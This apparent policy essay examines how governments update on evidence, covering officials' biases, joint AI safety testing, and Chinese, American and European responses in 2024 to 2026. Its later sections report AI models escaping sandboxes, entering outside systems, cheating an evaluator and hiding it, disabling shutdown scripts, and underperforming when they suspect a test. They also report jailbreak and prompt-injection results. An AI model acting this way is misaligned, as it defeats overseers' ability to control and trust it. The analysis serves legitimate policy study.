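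Baekgaard and colleagues found that more evidence strengthened the effect of attitudes, although they had predicted that it would weaken it. A longer table may give a motivated reader more figures to choose from. Governments that hope to end an argument by publishing more tests may therefore be disappointed, although comparing two schools is very different from evaluating a frontier model.

Researchers have had mixed success in reducing officials' biases. Banuri and colleagues found that discussion among staff may reduce some biases. Christensen and Moynihan asked Danish councillors and voters to justify their reading of the figures. This made voters less biased, but councillors relied even more on their existing attitudes. Christensen and Moynihan think this is more likely due to the job than to stubborn political enthusiasts running for office, because the voters most interested in politics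 improved the most. Councillors spend much of their time defending positions, so a request for reasons may prompt them to defend the views they already hold.

The mayors in Brazil showed no confirmation bias and the councillors in Denmark showed a lot, probably because they were responding to different kinds of question. If so, officials should find it easier to learn from AI tests on subjects where their side has no fixed position. Officials in Washington should then learn more easily from tests of AI's hacking skill, which both parties fear, than from tests for loss of control, a risk the president has publicly dismissed.

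### From changed beliefs to changed policy

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether research changes what governments do. In late 2016 they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor explained that trials had found that such letters increase tax payments. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

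Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities. About 32% of those in the comparison group used reminders, and attending the session raised the share by 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about zero to 21 points. Among everyone invited, including those who did not attend, the increase was only about 4 points. Tax officials gave the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were trying to please the researchers.

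This experiment cannot show that mayors would have dropped the letters after a negative finding, because the instructor told every audience that letters work. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers both kinds of result. It follows up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran on their own messages to residents, with help from a national team of behavioural scientists. The cities later adopted the new message in 27% of cases.

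How well a message had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins (2024) points out that cities adopted 25% of the messages that had done worse than the old ones. It mattered much more whether the city already sent something similar. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing letters or emails, but only 12% of new messages. Cost does not explain this, because the pattern was the same for emails, which are free to send. DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. A department that sends a yearly letter can change the text when the letter is next due, but someone has to take the initiative to send a new message. Experts and practitioners who predicted the results expected cities to follow the evidence more closely than the cities did.

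The cities had commissioned these trials on their own residents, so they had no reason to distrust the source. Distrust of a rival's research is therefore only one reason evidence fails to change policy.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to argue about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from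 which humanity does not recover.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

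Persuasion explains only part of the small movement in the middle rows. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so their disagreement did not come from ignorance of it. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived on their continents.

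Both groups said it would matter to them whether METR or a similar testing group found before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the concerned would worry less if years of progress went by without it. Yet the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%.

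Bayes' rule shows why the gap is so hard to close. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, while three independent results with a ratio of 5 each would give a combined ratio of 125. In Rosenberg and colleagues' description of an informative question, an alarming answer would raise a less extreme sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4%, which is a ratio of about 3.5.

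The test is also worded ambiguously, so two governments that had named it as decisive could still disagree over whether a model had met it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked what avoiding shutdown would mean. It could mean renting space from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever one disappears, or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. An agent that enters another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not meet the definition by doing that alone.

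The project was small and its participants were not a random sample, so it is weak evidence of how common either view is. The forecasts also date from 2023, before the escapes of 2026, and the same people might answer differently now. In December 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which is an academic article on the same project rather than a second round.

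Disputes between scientists end in a similar way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. These researchers had collected new data together, while the forecasters mostly had only arguments to go on, so the forecasters' project is weak evidence that shared tests fail to change minds.

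### What carries over to national governments

The officials in these experiments were making small decisions, usually alone and in private. In the decision rule from the first section, a reminder letter has a cost C close to zero, so even a slight change in a mayor's beliefs can change whether the mayor sends one. Licensing frontier models could cost billions of dollars, so a cabinet could learn from a test as well as a Brazilian mayor would and still be right to keep its policy unchanged. The figure of 10 percentage points is therefore not a forecast of how often governments will follow evidence on AI.

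The experiments also leave out statements made for effect, because a mayor answering privately on a tablet has no reason to mislead a rival. A foreign ministry that privately raises its estimate of a danger may say nothing publicly, or may claim more than it believes, so its official texts may not show that its belief has changed.

Research on America's central bank comes closer to national policy, because the bank's committee sets interest rates for the whole country. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *Policy by Committee*, analysed the arguments committee members made over more than forty years of meetings. Members held different and lasting beliefs about how the economy works, so they drew different conclusions even though they shared a country, a legal mandate and the same data. The Chinese and US governments share none of these three things, so their disagreements about AI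 should last at least as long.

Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee often disagree but rarely vote against its decisions, according to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025). An official text on AI can conceal similar disagreement. Laarits and colleagues also found that the committee leaned towards the views of members whose beliefs had best fitted recent data. A government could therefore respond to evidence without any official changing their mind, if those who had predicted an incident gained influence after it.

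Some findings should apply to governments with little change. Ministers read summaries written by staff like those in Vivalt and Coville's sample, so the staff's overconfidence can affect how a result is described before a minister sees it. Specialists can catch such mistakes, but only if they are free to contradict their superiors.

The finding about inertia is probably the safest to extend to national governments, since a national bureaucracy has more routines than a city department. A test result is more likely to change policy if it feeds into an existing procedure. Canada's transport minister, for example, had a speech ready for each possible decision when the satellite data on the 737 MAX arrived.

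## 2024 to 2026: shared tests of AI models and what they changed

In November 2024, the safety institutes of ten governments began testing AI models together. By late 2026, officials could consult two international scientific assessments, and British and American testers had examined several Chinese models. China contributed to the assessments but not to the joint tests. Yet the finding most clearly reflected in a Chinese official text concerned an accident at an American company.

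### Three rounds of joint testing

The ten institutes belong to Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor India is a member of their network.

| Round | Leaders | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | A pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Safety rules in English and nine other languages |
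| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Agents handling private data, fraud and hacking tasks |

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third round, the largest so far. In one half, agents attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, Hindi and Kiswahili, and testers checked whether the agents leaked private information or helped with fraud. In English, the agents passed about 40% of the time. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier round that tested only conversation. The tasks and models differed between rounds, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

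The institutes also checked whether AI models could mark the answers. The marks from these "judges" differed from human markers' in 23 to 28% of cases, usually because the judges were too lenient. If people pass 40 of an agent's 100 answers and a judge passes those plus another 23, the judge's pass rate is 63%, and officials who see only that figure will think most of the answers were safe.

In the other half, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same two hacking benchmarks on two models, then changed one setting at a time. The test computers had faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some low scores may have reflected a poor test. The network's members examined their tools and methods before anything depended on the results, whereas American and Soviet scientists in 1959 argued about instruments and methods after the data had come in, when a treaty depended on the answer.

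The institutes identified the models only as A to F, so governments cannot use the results to restrict a specific model. The network intended the exercise to improve testing methods, and it probably did, but it gave officials no new reason to fear any particular product.

American participation also declined. For both the second and third rounds, the participant lists in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) include the other nine members but not the United States. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) still counted only three published rounds in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

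Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in all three rounds. The institutes that led a round also ran the models. Kenya's staff began by annotating data and later wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no document shows them running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. An institute may have done more than the documents record, but if Kenyan officials cannot repeat a test, they have to trust the institutes in London or Singapore. In the acid rain talks, by contrast, the Soviet bloc had its own modelling centre in Moscow.

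### Two scientific assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on the first edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. China, Britain and the EU also backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the American government did not. The chairman and the method had stayed much the same, so the change of American president explains the lack of American backing better than any change in the science.

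The experts who wrote the first edition disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Governments with opposite views could each find support in that passage. When the second edition came up at the Delhi summit, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

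Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July. The panel's mandate is to set out where scientists agree and disagree, without recommending policies. According to Rudaw, the panel found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) led with the panel's warning about catastrophic harm.

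A statement that there is no guarantee should change a reader's view only slightly, because a careful scientist would make it whether the probability was 1% or 50%. The finding about shutdown is more informative. Bengio leads both projects, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

Other parts of the UN report may matter more to many developing countries. According to the United Nations, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, praised the report for describing in a "shared scientific language" how AI can widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind.

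### Tests of a rival's models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working with. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

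CAISI also measured prices, downloads and how often the models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably regard the report as trade promotion and distrust even its security results, which were the most useful part. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's models.

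DeepSeek has reportedly run its own tests for hacking ability and self-replication, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that it did not publish them. American and Chinese testers may therefore have reached similar conclusions about the same company without being able to compare them.

The next big test was narrower and involved a second government. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It has two parts. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

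| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* both report the 76.2% average. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% and had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

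The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare ability but do not show which model would help a criminal more in practice. The American models are stronger, but they often refuse to help customers with attacks. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which is weaker but may not refuse.

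Some of the results rest on few attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The result of zero out of 41 is firmer, since it makes a true rate above about 7% unlikely. UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary and note that the simulated network had no defenders.

Readers drew different lessons from the gap. Lutnick presented it as proof of American leadership. Shen wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered more generally whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese companies might have to speed up to "feel the risks".

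The assessment comes closer to a shared evaluation than the DeepSeek assessment did. A Chinese laboratory can check Kimi K3's score by running ExploitBench itself, because the benchmark and the model are both public. It cannot check the American models' scores, because the testers did not name those models and the public versions have their safeguards on.

In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The assessment may have contributed, but so may the escapes of that summer and the state security minister's public warning about AI-driven attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the new model's weights too, so a skilled user might be able to train the ability back in.

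### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also left test environments and entered outside systems. In August UK AISI reported that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model had acted against real people and systems during AISI's tests without being told to attack, according to the security company NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. These disclosures are strong evidence that the events happened, because each embarrassed the organisation that made it.

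The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first short report, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the OpenAI case. The report draws on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR. The panel found that between May and July, agents bypassed restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without anyone directing the individual steps. It gives no probability for a severe loss of control.

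In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI has a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. He says all three came together that summer. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but it worries more about training methods that lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

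Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary liability. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be at fault for containing a model poorly even if the model has learned to break rules. But the remedies differ, because a court can make a company pay for damage without deciding whether its model was misaligned.

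Kimi K3's test in August is harder to interpret. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, claimed that the model escaped from UK AISI's sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Neither the institute nor Moonshot immediately commented. The model did not try to break into other organisations. Thorbecke writes that it "exploited a loophole" in the sandbox, which is also consistent with a mistake by whoever set it up.

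A configuration error would explain only the third of Bengio's three conditions, the surroundings. To judge whether the model had a worrying goal, an official would need to know what its instructions were and how hard it had to work to get out. If the sandbox had an obvious gap and nobody had told the model to stay inside, a model with a dangerous tendency might leave 60% of the time and a merely diligent one 40%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the sandbox was sound and the instructions were clear, the figures might be 30% and 3%, a ratio of 10. An official who initially put the chance of a dangerous tendency at 10% would raise it to about 14% in the first case and 53% in the second.

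Yaron Singer, the head of Frontier Security, concluded that Kimi K3's lack of safeguards made it "a very good hacking model". Two weeks earlier, the British and American testers had also found its safeguards weak, but they ranked its ability well below that of the best models. Singer's company works in cybersecurity, so it has some interest in alarming readers. Publishing the sandbox settings and a record of the model's actions would resolve much of the uncertainty.

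### What reached China's Framework 3.0

Xinhua (新华网, 2026), in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), dates TC260's third framework to 14 September. The framework contains two boxes about AI models that act in unexpected ways. TC260 attributes the first to "industry reports" and the second to research and tests. It does not name these sources, but the details in the boxes narrow down which ones it could mean.

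| Behaviour in the boxes | Likely source | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses to stop and changes or disables the shutdown script | Palisade Research's tests of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 | Strong, because the details are the same |
| A model notices a test, then performs worse or hides what it did | Apollo Research's experiments from late 2024, or developers' own safety reports | Moderate, with several candidates |
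| A model breaks out to improve its test score and enters real outside systems | OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 | Very strong |
| Models complete multi-step attack simulations | UK AISI's tests of recent models | Moderate |

The drafters cannot have used the UN panel's September brief, because it appeared a week after the framework. They may have used Chinese summaries. On 21 August, a Chinese business newspaper published *AI 智能体失控风险* ("The risk of losing control of AI agents") by Fang (方, 2026), which discussed the July disclosures and a test record that Anthropic published in April.

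The shutdown result is less clear-cut than TC260's summary suggests. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. Palisade replied that some models still resisted under clearer instructions. TC260 left out this dispute, though its advice to watch for such behaviour would make sense whoever is right.

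Two of the four signs of movement described in the first section are present: an official text cites test results, though without naming them, and its wording changed after the results appeared. TC260 might have added a chapter on agents anyway, because Chinese companies were selling so many of them. But the sentence about entering outside systems to raise a test score almost certainly comes from the July incident.

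The drafters wrote of "individual models" and did not mention that the best-known cases were American. They complain about export controls in the same chapter, so they were willing to criticise the United States. If they had wanted the boxes mainly as propaganda, they would probably have said where the models came from. State-owned and local media also followed the story. A week after the UN brief was released, Qingzhou's broadcaster (青州广电, 2026) discussed it in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* ("How can countries guard the boundaries together when AI oversteps?").

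The third sign, a legal duty or public money, is missing. On state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies (CCTV News [央视新闻], 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, "AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). That gives companies some reason to follow it, but no company has to. The fourth sign would be TC260 keeping its wording when Chinese developers of agents object to the cost. After two and a half months, it is too early to tell whether it will.

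### Washington, Brussels, London and Delhi

Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In UK AISI's tests, the model had a 68.6% success rate on the hardest hacking tasks, according to Digital Today. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4%, and completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. By July the best model completed it in seven, which suggests rapid progress if the conditions were the same.

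Trump's order on testing the hacking skill of frontier models came two months after Mythos. The timing and subject suggest that Mythos influenced it. Until then, his administration had told agencies to remove obstacles to AI, but now it was building a classified testing process. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that models were already becoming too capable for the older hacking benchmarks.

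Washington responded less to the July incidents than to Mythos, although the incidents seem more alarming. The White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a safety meeting in August, according to a headline in The Straits Times, and in September company leaders signed the voluntary accord with Trump. Mythos raised a danger that American officials already feared, that hackers and foreign states would have better tools, while the escapes raised one that the president had dismissed. The experiments on officials suggest that they find it harder to accept evidence of a danger they have dismissed.

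| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official text cites a result | Yes, without naming the source | Hard to tell, because the tests are classified | Officials cite the incidents in public |
| Wording changed | Yes, on agents and loss of control | Yes, on cyberattacks | The law already covered both |
| Duty or public money | No new duty | Government testing, voluntary for companies | Existing duties, with investigations planned |
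| Held when costly | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | A fine or a ban on a model would be the test |

The incidents gave the European Commission its first important cases under rules that lawmakers had written two years earlier. They show that evidence can matter without changing anyone's mind. European officials had already accepted loss of control as a risk, but had lacked a reason to use their powers against a particular company.

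The UK's main role has been to produce evidence. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and it wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report* partly to give governments a shared understanding of them. By July 2026 it had also tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, on the same kinds of task, and had announced plans to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public (UK AISI).

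India's government is the hardest to judge because its AI governance guidelines, from November 2025, and the summit declaration, from February 2026, both came before Mythos and the escapes. If India counted incidents at foreign laboratories as evidence of harm in the national risk assessment that the guidelines propose, that would be a clear sign that its position had shifted.

### When a model suspects a test

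In December 2026 UK AISI reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its makers intend. This does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in half of all tests when it suspects nothing, but in only 5% when it suspects a test, and a safe model misbehaves in 2% either way. If the dangerous model suspects 96% of tests, its chance of passing one is

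0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.932

A safe model passes 98% of the time and a dangerous one 93.2%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 0.95. An official who started with a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous would lower it only to 9.6% after a pass. If the model never suspected anything, the same pass would lower the estimate to about 5.4%. Suspicion also makes failures less informative, reducing their likelihood ratio from 25 to 3.4, but they remain much more informative than passes.

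Governments that doubt the danger and those that fear it should both be cautious about a long series of clean results, because more passes add little evidence if the model recognises every test. In the third joint round, the testers concluded that realistic tasks and tools might make models less likely to notice a simulation. Real incidents are less prone to this problem, which is one reason the Hugging Face case drew more attention than any planned test.

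### Secrecy and suspicion of motive

American testers classify their most important measurements and Chinese companies keep theirs private, so neither side can check much of what the other knows. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network would also show attackers how to do it. But a rival who sees only the report's conclusion has to decide how far to trust the author.

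Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The *Global Times* makes the same accusation in its attack on Anthropic. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic was ahead of its Chinese rivals and a general slowdown could preserve that lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but not using it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

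Anthropic also described such dangers in the prospectus for its share sale, where they could deter investors. But American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and their lawyers tend to list everything. The test failures Anthropic has published are better evidence because outsiders such as METR can examine what happened.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it assesses. Such ties could bias a panel towards its donors' views on catastrophic risk, though the UN panel's first brief was unflattering to OpenAI. A government that already wants to ignore the panel can use the allegation as an excuse.

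### Tests that rivals could trust

Open-weight models are the easiest place to start with shared tests. A Chinese and an American laboratory could run an agreed test on the same model file and compare results without sharing secrets. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. This approach would miss the most capable models, which American companies keep closed. A public test may also leak into training data and inflate later scores.

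To check whether their methods work, testers also need models whose flaws are known in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. American and Chinese testers could set each other similar tests, and a team that kept finding the planted flaws would earn some trust, even from a government that dislikes its sponsor.

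Adan and colleagues argue that participants also need control over what gets tested, how, and what gets published, and enough money and computing power to continue. Singapore is an obvious host for such work because it helped lead all three joint rounds and later ran a smaller exercise with a partner on how agents leak data in routine tasks (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*). The research agenda in Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes assessing loss-of-control risk and building secure places to test.

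Chinese and Western methods have moved closer on misuse. In 2024 one Chinese institute's tests still treated dangerous chemicals as a category of illegal content. In a November 2025 report, CAICT, a state-affiliated institute, rated two of 15 Chinese code-writing models as high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT was concerned partly with how often non-professionals could produce complete attack code with a model's help. That is close to the American question of what a model adds to an amateur's ability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, also recommend biology benchmarks that Western researchers built.

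Incident reports could be a second kind of shared data. The UN panel notes that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code allows two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure. Thorbecke thinks companies and researchers should also exchange information directly, because governments do not always answer. During the 2023 balloon crisis, Beijing declined a crisis-line call from the Pentagon.

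### Whether to wait for proof

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt unnecessary or useless measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may see the harm happen first. Stephen Casper and two colleagues argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours inaction, partly because companies hold much of the evidence. They recommended starting with rules that produce information, such as registration and reporting requirements.

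A forthcoming test is not in itself a reason to delay a safety rule. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and would prevent $60 billion of expected losses a year if the danger is real, and a shared test will settle in one year whether it is. A government that puts the probability at 10% expects the rule to save only $6 billion in that year, so it should wait. At 20%, the expected saving is $12 billion, so the government should adopt the rule now, run the test anyway, and repeal the rule if the danger proves unreal. The break-even probability is about 17%.

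This reasoning assumes that the government would repeal the rule. The United States let the 737 MAX fly again after 20 months, but the EU has kept its "provisional" ban on five beef hormones for more than two decades. People who want to wait for evidence can fairly point to cases like the hormone ban. They have a weaker case against rules that mainly require testing and reporting, because those rules cost less and help settle the question.

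Zhang and colleagues propose that governments decide in advance how they would respond to a test result. They recommend that Chinese regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and maintain a "frontier safety policy", which sets out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for, the score that counts as alarming, and the safeguards that must follow. They show that such policies would fit prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of China's existing emergency system, and that the EU's code and the laws of California and New York already have similar provisions. Regulators in all these places could then agree on a threshold while the consequences of crossing it are still hypothetical. But a threshold only works if the test can detect the ability, and TC260's first box describes models that deliberately perform worse when they notice they are being tested.
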